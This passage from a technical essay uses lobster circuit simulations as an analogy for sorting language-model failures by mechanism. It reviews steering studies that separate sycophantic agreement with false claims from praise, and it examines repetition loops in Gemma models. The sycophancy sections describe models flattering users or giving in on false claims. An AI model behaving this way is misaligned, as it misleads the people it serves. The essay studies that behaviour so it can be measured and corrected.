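Simulations of a lobster's nervous system show that very different mechanisms can produce nearly the same behaviour. A small group of neurons controls part of the lobster's stomach by firing electrical bursts in a repeating sequence called the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simplified this circuit to three model cells connected by seven synapses.

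They gave four of the synapses five possible strengths and the other three six. They also used five versions of two of the cells and six versions of the third. Simulating every combination required

5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits.

The cells fired in the right order in 4,047,375 of the circuits, or 20%. The researchers then applied a stricter test, using recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, and required each to fall within two standard deviations of its average in the lobsters. Of all the circuits, 452,516 passed, or 2.2%.

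These circuits included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses could take any tested strength, from no connection to nearly the strongest possible effect. The remaining synapse was weak in almost every circuit, as it is in real lobsters. Two circuits with very similar rhythms differed by at least a factor of three in every property the researchers compared.

The simulations show that, in this model, similar behaviour doesn't require similar settings. The settings still matter, since almost 98% of the circuits failed the stricter test. The simulations don't settle how many mechanisms there are. All the circuits share a template of three cells and seven possible connections, so a researcher could count them as one mechanism with many settings. But a researcher predicting the effect of weakening one synapse would have to distinguish between the circuits.

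The simulations don't directly prove anything about language models. The circuits represent different animals, so the closest comparison is with separately trained models. Two loops in a single language model come from the same weights and can differ only in how the model uses those weights. Prinz and colleagues also tried every combination on a grid, whereas training selects a language model's weights and may favour some solutions.

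*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, a later paper on the same lobster circuit, points out that disturbing circuits can reveal differences that their normal activity hides. Using a model of the circuit, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) found in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* that its rhythm tolerated changes to the connections between cells better than changes to the cells themselves. Comparing AI models that loop in similar ways could likewise show which of their parts can vary without changing the behaviour.

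### Dividing sycophancy by intervention

Researchers have already used interventions to divide one behavioural label for language models, sycophancy, which covers both excessive agreement with users and flattery of them. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two have a common internal basis in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*.

The researchers used arithmetic and simple factual questions in which the user first offers an answer, such as "I believe 18 − 12 = 5". They separately varied whether the user was right and whether the reply contained praise, such as "You are brilliant". They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion, so that agreeing with a false claim couldn't simply reflect ignorance. They could then compare agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise as separate behaviours.

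For each behaviour, they calculated a direction in the residual stream:

w = (average state with the behaviour) − (average state without it)

They then steered the model by adding a multiple of w at one layer. The table gives the average change in the target behaviour across all layers, followed by the average of the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours, both in percentage points.

| Model | Agreement with false claims | Agreement with true claims | Praise |
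|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

Each direction mainly affected its own behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, this remained true after the researchers removed the parts of the model's state associated with the other two behaviours. Llama's praise direction was less selective, changing another behaviour by almost 8 points on average.

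The evidence was weaker in long conversations where users kept pressing a false belief. Steering Qwen3-30B towards agreement with false claims made it give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns when it was steered towards agreement with true claims. But both kinds of steering increased the number of times it changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

Vennemeyer and colleagues have good evidence that no single control governs all three behaviours, but weaker evidence that the mechanisms are fully separate. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25, the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. The model may therefore detect both kinds of agreement in the same way before it distinguishes between them. Praise had a separate direction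 throughout.

In the main experiment, the unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim. The steering therefore shows that the direction can produce sycophancy, but not that sycophancy normally arises from it. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions, a direction that controls a behaviour may be only one of several internal representations of it.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also explain why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as one thing. A direction calculated from a mixture of behaviours overlaps with the direction for each of them. For example, the average of two perpendicular directions of equal length has a cosine of 0.71 with both, so steering along it can change both behaviours. Similarly, an edit that reduces both verbatim loops and list collapses could be acting on two separate mechanisms.

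A further split may be useful for only some models. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguished giving in on a fact from adopting the user's opinion. They trained a classifier to recognise one from the model's internal states, then tested it on the other. They scored the classifier by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

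| Model | Trained on facts: facts → opinions | Trained on opinions: opinions → facts | Cosine between steering directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.98 → 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 → 0.61 | 0.92 → 0.70 | −0.11 |

The two kinds look much alike inside Gemma but not inside Llama. When Baez and colleagues steered Llama with one combined direction, the lowest rates they reached were 11% for facts and 14% for opinions. With two separate directions, the lowest rates were 9% and 7%. Some improvement was likely anyway, because two adjustable strengths allow more settings. Still, splitting the label seems to have helped correct the behaviour in Llama, while the Gemma results give little reason to expect the same benefit there.

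### Three ways to label repetition

The simplest policy is to keep labels that describe the output, such as "verbatim loop" and "list collapse". Software can apply these labels to any model, including one whose internals are private. The labels also keep their meaning when theories about causes change, so developers can compare how often each behaviour occurs across models and over time. They are therefore the best choice for detection and reporting, but they don't indicate which fix will work.

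A second policy is to classify outputs by mechanism. If verbatim loops and list collapses depended on the same copying circuit, they would belong in one category. Two verbatim loops could belong in different categories if one began when the model couldn't recall a fact and the other began with a correct run of digits. Medicine offers an example. De Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, argues that the mechanism of a disease explains why its symptoms, prognosis and response to treatment tend to occur together. Labelling loops by mechanism would be very useful for predicting and fixing them, but researchers don't yet know enough to do this for most outputs, and categories that work in one model may fail in another.

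The third policy is to record several fields for each kind of output, corresponding roughly to the levels of cause set out at the start. Here is how it might look for two of the Gemma 4 models:

| Field | Verbatim loops in the 26B model | List collapses in E2B |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A phrase repeats exactly | Numbering continues but the entry stays the same |
| Trigger | Possibly a fact it can't recall; not tested | Possibly running out of names; not tested |
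| Training source | Unknown | Unknown |
| Components | Three experts suspected, not confirmed | Neurons in layers 10 and 12 can influence it |
| Response to intervention | Disabling the experts did no better than disabling random ones | Editing the neurons removed all six held-out loops with reasoning off; random edits left three to five |

The two kinds of output in the table come from different models, and nobody has tested the same components in both, so the different entries under "Components" don't show that the mechanisms differ. A record for E4B would be more informative, because zeroing three neurons in that one model reduced both forms.

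Keeping such records takes more work, and researchers may fill empty fields with guesses. They should distinguish "not tested" from "tested with no effect" and name the model each time. They also have to choose a level of detail for the components, so the fields don't remove the difficulty Craver raised. But the fields make that choice visible, and they let researchers record that two outputs match in form without implying that they share a cause.

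### The risks of lumping and splitting

The best case for grouping verbatim loops with list collapses is that they do much the same harm. Either can use up the rest of an answer without adding anything, and a program could stop both by checking for new content. Larger categories also provide more data. The unedited Gemma models produced only 46 loops in the held-out tests, so dividing those by form, trigger and component would leave very few of each. If both forms depend on one copying stage, a single repair could fix both. At the extreme, splitting by internal differences would divide one lobster rhythm into 452,516 kinds.

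The main danger of lumping different failures together is expecting a repair to work on outputs it doesn't affect. Suppose a test set contains 90 verbatim loops and 10 list collapses, and a repair removes 90% of the loops but none of the list collapses. A developer who counts them together will report an 81% reduction in failures. In a product where half the failures are list collapses, the same repair would remove only 45% of them all.

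Splitting a behavioural category can prevent that mistake and limit side effects. Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that a broad intervention against sycophancy could also suppress agreement with true claims. A repetition penalty that treats all copying alike can damage correct mathematics, as DRY did. A developer who could separate harmful loops from useful copying could target the loops and leave the useful copying alone.

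But splitting can create categories that don't last. In the 31B Gemma model, the neurons chosen from a *Firefly* loop mostly differed from those chosen from a loop on *The Wire*. Treating each set as a separate mechanism could lead developers to build a new repair for every prompt, even if the sets differed because the ranking was unstable.

Narrow categories can also hide a failure that changes form. In the longer Gemma tests, editing the 26B model removed most of its verbatim loops, but fewer outputs finished because more ended in self-correction or list collapse. Counting only verbatim loops would make the edit look like a success. Developers should therefore count all unfinished outputs, even when a repair targets only one kind of failure.

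Researchers can test whether dividing a behavioural category by mechanism helps them choose repairs. They could sort a set of loops by suspected mechanism, use the groups to predict which repair will work on new prompts, and compare these predictions with ones based only on the form of the output. If the groups don't improve the predictions, there is little reason to use them for repair.
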